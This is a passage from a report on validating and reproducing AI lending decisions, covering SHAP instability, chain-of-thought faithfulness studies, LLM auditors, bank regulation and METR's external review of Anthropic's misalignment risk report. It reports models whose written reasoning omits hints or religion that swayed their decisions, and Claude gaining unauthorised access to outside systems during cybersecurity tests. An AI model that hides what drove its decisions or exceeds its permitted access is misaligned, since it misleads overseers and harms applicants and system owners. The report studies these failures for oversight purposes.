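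| Ten agents, temperature zero | 98.1% | 2 / 15 / 15 | 0.80 |
| One model call, no temperature sent | 86.3% | 32 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Fifty agents, no temperature sent | 74.4% | 0 / 2 / 30 | 0.21 |

At temperature zero, the single call produced identical text in every run, although it ignored the differences between applicants.

A low D is a useful warning, but a high D proves little. A system that assigned verdicts by the first letter of the applicant's surname could score close to 1. The model was also small and weak, and a validator who read the 32 verdicts would have spotted the problem quickly. Han's point is that an automated reproducibility check would have missed it.

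### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution is meant to explain an output by giving each input a share of it. The most common method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff fairly among players.

Suppose a model uses card utilisation and missed payments to predict default, and it predicts a 20% chance for the average applicant and 40% for one woman. If the reviewer keeps only her card utilisation and fills in the other input from other people's records, the average prediction is 30%. If the reviewer keeps only her missed payment, it is 26%. Utilisation therefore adds 10 points if it comes first (20 to 30) and 14 if it comes second (26 to 40), for an average of 12. The missed payment adds 6 points if it comes first (20 to 26) and 10 if it comes second (30 to 40), for an average of 8. The two averages add up to the 20-point difference between her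 prediction and the average applicant's.

M inputs have 2ᴹ possible combinations, which is over a million for 20 inputs. KernelSHAP, a popular method, tries a random sample of them, so its ranking of the inputs can change between runs even if the model and the applicant stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues used two public credit datasets to test whether repeated explanations of the same score agree. They explained each of 50 applicants' scores 30 times without changing the model, and compared the three most important inputs from each run. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs two lists share divided by the number that appear in either.

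| Method | German Credit, 20 inputs | Card defaults, 23 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 100 samples | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 samples | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP, 5,000 samples | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score of 0.76 probably means that the reasons differ more often than the roughly one run in four that Zhou and colleagues infer. Two lists of three inputs that have two in common score only 0.5, because they share two of four distinct inputs. If most differing lists differ by one input, then nearly half of all pairs differ.

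TreeSHAP gets a perfect score because it uses the structure of boosted trees to calculate the shares exactly. A bank with a tree model should use it. Neural networks have no such shortcut. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refused applicant. In one run, SHAP attributed her refusal mainly to the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the next run, on the same model, it attributed the refusal to her savings, her current account and her credit history. The model was confident about the refusal both times. Hwang and colleagues advise treating any single explanation as one draw from a distribution.

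Retraining also changes the ranking of inputs. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared 100 models of credit card default. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four, but the order of inputs in the middle of the ranking varied considerably.

Even an exact attribution doesn't show the applicant what would have changed the result. In the example, the missed payment's share is 8 points, but removing it lowers her score by 10, from 40% to 30%. A dishonest developer can also exploit the method. In a 2020 experiment described by Zhou and colleagues, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real applications but behaved harmlessly on the artificial applications that such explainers generate. On financial data, the sensitive input dropped out of the explanations' top ranks in 85% to 100% of cases.

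### What a model writes about its own reasons

A language model can also write an explanation, which takes little compute and usually reads well. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, checked such explanations on data about bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring financial licences. They asked four small models whether each input would raise, lower or not affect the prediction, and compared the answers with SHAP values. When asked to give a rationale, the best model matched on 57% of inputs and the worst on 29%, while guessing would match on about a third. The comparison is rough because the questions concerned inputs in general rather than individual cases, and the SHAP values were estimates. Producing those estimates also took many model calls, about 440 for each loan application.

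The written steps of reasoning models look more promising. Researchers test them by slipping a hint into a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers that the hint influenced. Young cites earlier results from Chen and colleagues of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages depend on how the answers are classified, since three methods applied to the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

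A bank that saves only a model's visible answer can lose evidence of what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which used the same 12 models, found that in 55.4% of cases where a hint influenced the answer, the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer didn't. However, a provider may never release the hidden reasoning.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in loan decisions, without planted hints. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of synthetic applications that differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped within a pair, the model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable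 concern when it refused one application, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved the other.

A reviewer can still find mistakes in written reasoning, such as an income given as $30,000 when the applicant's payslip shows $50,000. But if the reasoning doesn't mention religion, the reviewer can't conclude that religion played no part in the decision.

### Repeated runs

If explanations are unreliable, a reviewer can study the model's behaviour instead. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance accepts interpretability measures or comparison with other models where evaluating a model's theory is impractical, but it excludes generative AI. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by Wells Fargo employees, describes how validators at a large bank could extend the older guidance to language models. The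 proposed tests include replicating outputs, benchmarking and stress scenarios. They are intended mostly for summaries and drafts, which people have to grade because no later event shows whether a summary was right.

The simplest behavioural test is to run the same application many times and report how often each verdict appears. If the system refuses an applicant in 24 of 30 runs, its true refusal rate for her is probably between 63% and 90%. The refusal was therefore typical of the system, but another run could have approved her application.

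Close cases need many runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined how many runs a majority vote needs to match the majority verdict from 50 runs. For questions on which the model often changed its verdict, 15 runs gave a 90% match, and for the hardest of these, even 50 runs weren't enough for a 95% match.

A unanimous verdict can still be wrong. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language models predicted which of two versions of a product would do better in a trial. Their verdicts were unanimous on 33 trials, and 25 of those were right. Always picking the second version would have been right on 31. The sample is too small to settle how well the method works, but the result suggests that a model can repeat one mistaken assumption in every run.

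### Controlled changes to the input

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested how much the wording of a complaint affects its outcome, using 1,000 complaints from an American consumer-finance database. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested different ages, education levels, incomes and places, with instructions to preserve every fact. Three systems then decided whether the complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

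Style barely affected the averages. Rates of monetary awards differed between groups by at most half a percentage point, and changing the facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style. But GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money on two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. For GPT-5-mini, 22.9% of complaints had at least one version that got a different decision. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a group average, so a fairness audit that compares those averages could pass this system despite its inconsistent decisions.

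Some of that disagreement has causes other than style. When Priest gave GPT-4o-mini identical texts again, it chose a different remedy for 2.8% of them. Some rewrites also changed a fact that might matter. One checking model flagged 3.3% of the rewrites for this, and another flagged 11.7%. Removing the flagged rewrites only reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement from 5.0% to 4.7% in the sample Priest checked.

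A reviewer can only test the changes to an application that someone thinks of. Arcuschin and colleagues widened the search by having a language model read 30 applications and propose features that might matter. They then tested each proposal statistically and found influences that earlier studies had not looked for, such as the formality of the writing. The result is still an average over many applicants, so it can't establish that religion or formality decided any one applicant's case.

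### Comparison with a second model

A bank can give the same application to another model and investigate any disagreement. How much agreement is worth depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each is wrong with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose each of the two models is wrong about 10% of applicants. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1% of applicants. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.25 among 15 open-weight models judging the same claims. At that correlation, both would be wrong about 3.25% of applicants. When the two models agreed on a yes-or-no verdict, they would be wrong 3.8% of the time, which is more than the 1.2% expected with independent errors but still well below the 10% for one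 model alone.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. Choosing a more accurate second model may not lower the correlation, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

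A different type of model is not necessarily independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that a system other than a conventional language model had confidently gotten wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if the errors were independent. In some of these cases, the official answer may itself have been odd. For loans, a plain credit formula is probably a better comparison than a second language model, because a reviewer can at least work out why its result differs.

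### Language models as auditors

Some firms have one language model audit others. Arslan (2026) tested this in *Audit Without Verification*, using a simulated supply chain. Six agents handled an order in turn, and each filed a report. Arslan introduced a fault, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier records, at one of the first five steps. A separate model then had to name the step where the fault began.

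The agents' reports could include a "suspected origin". The table shows how often the auditor was right when the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

| What the auditor read | An agent had named the true origin | No agent had named it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the suspected origin | 70.5% | 4.1% |
| The same reports without it | 55.7% | 45.2% |
| The original documents | 76.7% | 60.3% |

Picking one of the five steps at random would be right 20% of the time. The auditor was right only 4.1% of the time, so it was mostly repeating the agents' mistakes. It also repeated their false alarms. In runs with no fault, it never accused anyone if all the agents stayed silent, but if an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34% of runs with one agent model and 63% with the other.

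Stronger auditors also did worse when they were shown the agents' mistaken suspicions. When the agents were wrong, GPT-5 found the true origin in 5% of cases with their suspicions included and 28% without them. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 13.5% of cases with the suspicions and 52.5% without them.

Deleting the suspicions does harm when they are right. On the figures in the table, deletion helps overall if the agents miss the true origin more than about 26% of the time, since 14.7 / (14.7 + 41.2) ≈ 0.26. In a second simulation, of software development, deletion did no clear harm. Both settings were artificial, but the lesson for a bank is that the auditor should get the payslip and the bank statements, and should not see the first model's conclusion before reaching its own.

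Original documents alone don't make a model's review reliable. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models judging the reliability of sources responded to methodological language but hardly at all to impossible statistics, and extended reasoning didn't fix this. A bank should have ordinary software check the arithmetic.

### Outcomes and limits on use

Reviewers can back-test a model without access to its reasoning, but applicants it refused have no repayment record to test. A bank can collect those records by lending to a random sample of refused applicants. Suppose it lends to 200 of them and 30 default. The default rate among refused applicants is then probably between 10% and 20%, and if the bank breaks even at a 25% default rate, its system is too strict.

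This is expensive, and it evaluates the refusals as a group. A three-year loan can also outlast the hosted model used to approve it, so the bank may get the evidence after it has moved to another model.

Limits on use work immediately. A bank might let a language model approve loans of up to $5,000 and send everything else, including every refusal, to a person. A thousand bad approvals could cost no more than $5 million. The limit caps the damage but doesn't show whether any decision was right. Human review doesn't protect refused applicants if the reviewer just confirms the model's recommendation, so it would help to have the reviewer decide before seeing it. Han also expects staff to lose the ability to check a system if they seldom do it properly, which is plausible, though Han hasn't tested it.

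### Extracted facts and re-runnable rules

The bank can also redesign the system so that less of the decision is hidden. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes 13 ways of combining language models with executable rules. In the one most relevant to loans, the model reads a document and proposes facts, each with a supporting quotation. Software checks that the quotation appears word for word in the document and that the fact's value appears in the quotation. Rules then determine whether to accept the fact and what follows from it. The system stores each answer with its date, model and prompt, so a reviewer can re-run the rules without the model.

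The quotation check catches invented figures, but it can't catch facts the model left out or real figures put in the wrong place. For example, a payslip may show both this month's pay and the total for the year, and either would pass. Reviewers still have to compare a sample of extractions with the documents, as they would with any data feed.

Language models can also draft the rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) presents an engine that applies rules a model has written from official sources, and reports complete consistency with the benchmark's formal rules. The paper acknowledges that this consistency follows from running the rules deterministically. If the model misread the source, the engine will apply the misreading every time, so experts have to test the rules on cases with known answers.

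These designs don't always win. Handschuh and colleagues report cases in which a language model alone did as well as the combination or better.

### Three positions and one refused loan

Suppose a hosted model rejects a loan application, partly because it counts two missed payments in the applicant's file. The applicant says she missed only one, and her bank statement supports her. By the time she complains, the provider has withdrawn the model.

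Han argues that a bank should delegate only as much authority as its evidence can support. Under this rule, the model could have summarised the applicant's file, but a person would have made the decision, and she could have asked that person to look again. Human underwriters' decisions aren't reproducible either, but banks have long-established ways of reviewing them. The harm from this rule falls on other applicants. If the model would have wrongly refused 300 people out of 10,000 and the underwriters wrongly refuse 500, the rule turns away 200 more good borrowers, who will probably never find out that they were wrongly refused.

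Someone who thinks statistical assurance is enough would start from those 200 people. On this view, a bank that has measured its error rates, tested for irrelevant influences and tracked repayments has done what matters, just as a doctor can prescribe a drug that works in trials without knowing exactly how. This is a good argument for the lending programme as a whole, but the applicant learns only that the system wrongly refuses 3% of good borrowers and that she may be one of them. The bank could have told her how much the error in her file mattered if it had re-run the file 30 times with each number of missed payments, but the model is no longer available. Better statistics won't settle whether this is acceptable, because that depends on whether the bank owes her an answer about her own case or only a low chance of error.

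The third position is that only the re-runnable part of a system should decide. Suppose the model had extracted the facts and the bank had used the loan formula from earlier in the report, with its cutoff of 0.35. Her record shows a utilisation of 0.60, two missed payments and four years at her address:

z = −2.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.5, so p ≈ 0.378

The reviewer checks the quotation behind the second missed payment, sees that it was a payment that arrived on time, and corrects the count to one:

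z = −2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.9, so p ≈ 0.289

She should have got the loan. The reviewer needs only a few minutes and doesn't need the withdrawn model. This is by far the best of the three arrangements for a dispute about facts.

It helps her less if she objects to the formula itself. Suppose she did miss two payments, both during a hospital stay, and has paid on time ever since. The formula has no input for that, so it will refuse her every time. She then needs a person with the authority to override it, and the bank needs repayment records from similar borrowers to find out whether the formula should change.

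## What rules now ask of AI decisions

If an American bank refuses someone a consumer loan, the 2026 model risk guidance applies if the bank used boosted trees but not if it used a language model, even if both models were given the same file and applied the same policy. Other countries' rules cover different models, and few of those rules address whether the bank could reproduce the refusal.

### The footnote in SR 26-2

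In one footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other American agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from scope, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." They confirm there that the principles apply to other AI models, which include the neural networks and boosted trees that Zhang and Chu tested. Their language models are probably excluded, even though Zhang and Chu used them only to produce a score, because the exclusion depends on a model's type, not its use.

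The guidance covers only part of some systems. In the arrangement that worked best for the refused applicant in the previous section, a language model extracted the number of missed payments and a formula made the decision. The guidance covers the formula but not the extraction, where the mistake was. A validator could still review the extraction indirectly, since the agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk.

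For anything outside the guidance, the footnote refers banks to their own risk management and governance practices. The guidance isn't enforceable, so excluding a model from it matters less than it seems to, and the law applies to every kind of model. Under Regulation B, a consumer denied credit is entitled to the specific main reasons, and telling her that she missed a qualifying score isn't enough. But the regulation doesn't require the lender to be able to reproduce the denial. A bank that copies its reasons from a language model's own explanation may give her the wrong ones.

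Money-laundering alerts have even less protection. When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they also withdrew a 2021 statement on model risk management for banks' anti-money-laundering systems. In October 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and the banking agencies had already told banks that they need not document a decision *not* to report suspicious activity. If the agent in the furniture importer's case had cleared the alert, the reporting rules would probably not have required the bank to record why.

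In the bulletin announcing the guidance, the OCC (2026) wrote that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, and on banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. More than seven months later, they don't appear to have issued it. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) include a request for comment dated 11 September, but it concerns proposed guidance on third-party risk. That guidance could still matter for hosted models, since the provider is a third party.

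### What examiners ask in the meantime

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for guidance. By June, regulators were raising the subject in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

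On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework, announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, not systems that are smarter than people. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic AI, so it includes much of what SR 26-2 leaves out. Its sixteen components include one on documentation and auditability and another on internal audit and independent challenge.

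The OCC suggests rating a system by the possible consequences of its failure, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. This approach sorts systems better than SR 26-2, which would exclude the agent because it runs on fixed rules and the model because it is generative.

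The framework allows for the validation problems described in earlier sections. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its validation to a system's non-determinism, rate of change, and reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. A bank could read that as a reason to test a hosted model more often, or as permission to test it less thoroughly. The law firm also notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which would help detect errors that cancel out in an average.

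The OCC's framework creates no duties for banks, and nearly every suggestion in it contains the word "may". Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Still, a bank that knows the examiner has a list of sixteen topics will probably prepare for all of them.

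The framework is for OCC examiners, but state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September, the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. A week later, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year.

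### Was it right to leave generative AI out?

The agencies' reason, that the technology changes too fast, has some force. Banks used different hosted models in April 2026 than in December, and a detailed rule about temperature settings would have become outdated once providers began to reject them. The older methods also fit language models poorly, and bad guidance could have led banks to produce long documents about conceptual soundness that protected nobody. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* stresses that banks remain responsible for the risks regardless of what the agencies leave out.

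American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to sort out the hardest problems by themselves, and that examiners will ask about effective challenge regardless. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because banks that wanted to do the right thing had no federal framework aimed at generative AI between April and November, and the current one is addressed to examiners.

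The speed of change in AI is a reason to avoid detailed rules, but SR 26-2 has very few. Its definition of effective challenge doesn't depend on how the model works. The 2011 version lasted fifteen years, through the spread of machine learning, because it was general. The agencies could have applied the principles to every model and left the choice of tests open. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) makes the related argument that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

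### Britain, Europe, Canada and Singapore

The British rule is the clearest on reproduction. In supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, expects a model's documentation to be detailed enough for an independent third party with the relevant expertise to understand how the model works, identify its main assumptions and limitations, and replicate its parameter estimates and results.

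The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it covers a language model that writes "refuse". But nobody outside the provider could replicate a hosted model's parameter estimates. The PRA also expects banks to satisfy themselves that vendors' models have been validated to the banks' own standards. Taken literally, these expectations rule out using most hosted models for important decisions. Supervisors will presumably accept less, but the PRA's statement doesn't make clear how much less. The statement also covers only firms with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

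The European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects such models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The guide covers models used to calculate capital requirements, and banks already have to let third parties replicate the grades these models give borrowers. It does not cover a language model that decides on loans without affecting those grades.

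The EU's AI Act does cover that model, because it treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Such a system must automatically log events over its lifetime, and the organisation using it must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Logs alone would not have let the bank in the last section's example re-run its withdrawn model. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

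Under EU data protection law, an applicant refused by a fully automated decision can already ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit check. It held that such a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be one adequate way to explain them. To do that honestly, a company has to run the model again with different inputs. The ruling does not use the word "reproducible", but it comes closer to requiring reproducible AI decisions than the AI Act's logging duties do.

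Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to both banks and insurers and explicitly includes AI in its definition of a model. It calls for traceable data and for reviewers independent of the developers. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, July 2026) said that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions.

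In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and agents. It took comments until the end of January 2026 and planned to give firms twelve months to adapt after issuing the final version. In an earlier review of banks' practices, MAS listed reproducibility and auditability among the areas banks focused on when developing AI.

Applied to a hosted language model that refuses a consumer loan, the rules compare as follows.

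| Rule | Does it cover the model? | Must the bank be able to reproduce the refusal? | Who may challenge it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | No | No | The bank's own experts, if the bank chooses | Issued April 2026 |
| US: Regulation B | Yes | No, but the applicant is entitled to specific reasons | The applicant, in court, for discrimination | In force |
| UK: SS1/23 | Yes, at banks with approved capital models | An outside expert should be able to replicate results from the documentation | Independent validators | In effect since May 2024 |
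| EU: ECB guide | Only if the model affects capital ratings | Yes, under the replication rules | Validators, auditors and supervisors | Revised July 2025 |
| EU: AI Act | Yes | No, but the system must keep logs | Public authorities | Credit-scoring duties start December 2027 |
| Canada: E-23 | Yes | Data should be traceable | Independent reviewers | Starts May 2027 |
| Singapore: proposed guidelines | Yes | MAS has highlighted reproducibility as a practice | Reviewers inside the firm | Consultation closed January 2026 |

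### Who challenges the companies that build the models

A bank can't validate the internals of a hosted model, so it depends on whatever checks the provider has undergone. The closest thing to an outside validation of a leading AI company is the work of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR studies catastrophic risk rather than lending, but effective challenge requires the same conditions in both.

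In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its own models. It covers three threats, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* outlines: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claude, the family of models being assessed, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes its review.

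Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they thought it was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

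The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version didn't. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who checked the published argument carefully could therefore have come away with too favourable a view of that monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is to both organisations' credit, but a reviewer who needs the developer's permission to publish has an incentive to be gentle next time. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, partly because the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and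 that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

In October, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". In bank terms, they read the developer's documentation without running the model or seeing the underlying data. They clearly had the technical expertise required by the 2026 definition of effective challenge, but they only partly met the 2011 requirement to be "informed".

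Influence is METR's weakest point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The objection is correct and undermines the comparison, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR is more like an outside validator invited in by a bank, which can still provide effective challenge if the bank acts on the findings.

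### What changed after METR's reviews

The 2011 guidance suggested looking for a record of models that a bank changed because of a validation. For METR, part of that record consists of improvements to documents, which are useful but don't change the model. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

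In a stronger example, preparing for an outside review was enough to expose an incident that the developer had missed. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases of unauthorised access, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained such access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling material for METR, the reviewer, it found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

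Access has also improved, though Anthropic had promised this before the October review appeared. From 15 October, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as fully as its own risk team could, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

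Anthropic kept the right to redact. On 5 November, METR published two assessments based on extensive private data. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's findings may have affected the decision, but does not establish that they did.

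### Could an outsider reproduce the evidence?

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A reader therefore knows roughly where the gaps are but can't check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert with the same files might have reached a different conclusion.

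An outsider checking such a review can test a released model through its API, though not under the original execution conditions. They can't re-run an unreleased model or count the incidents in a company's private logs. A second reviewer with the same access as the first could do both, if the company kept the files.

In the search for incidents, that second reviewer should test Anthropic's first stage, which looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts to Claude for closer reading. Random sampling is nearly useless for this because incidents are so rare. If the reviewer drew 2,995 transcripts at random from the rest and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident, as with the loan decisions, that the error rate was below 0.1%. But with 472 million transcripts left, that could still mean missed incidents in up to about 472,000 of them.

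A better test would be to hide known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. Anthropic reports that its wider search found all four known incidents again. Even if those four were a fair test, the true detection rate could still be as low as 47%, because a search with that rate would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). They were probably an easy test, because the people who designed the search already knew what the incidents looked like. A reviewer could plant 60 new ones. If the search found them all, the reviewer could be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of incidents of that kind.

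Anthropic could also deposit hashes of the withheld files with a government body on the day of publication, as a bank can do with its decision records. This would make the redactions easier to check later without revealing anything now, but it wouldn't help the public judge the conclusion in the meantime.

Illinois will soon make some of this voluntary work a legal duty. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. A legal duty fixes the problem Gyges identified with reviews that depend on the developer's permission, since a developer can't cancel a required audit because it disliked the last one. But it doesn't guarantee a good audit. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor's incentives may be worse than METR's. An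 auditor who only confirms that the company followed its own safety framework does the same job as a bank's internal audit, and someone else will still have to test whether the models are safe.
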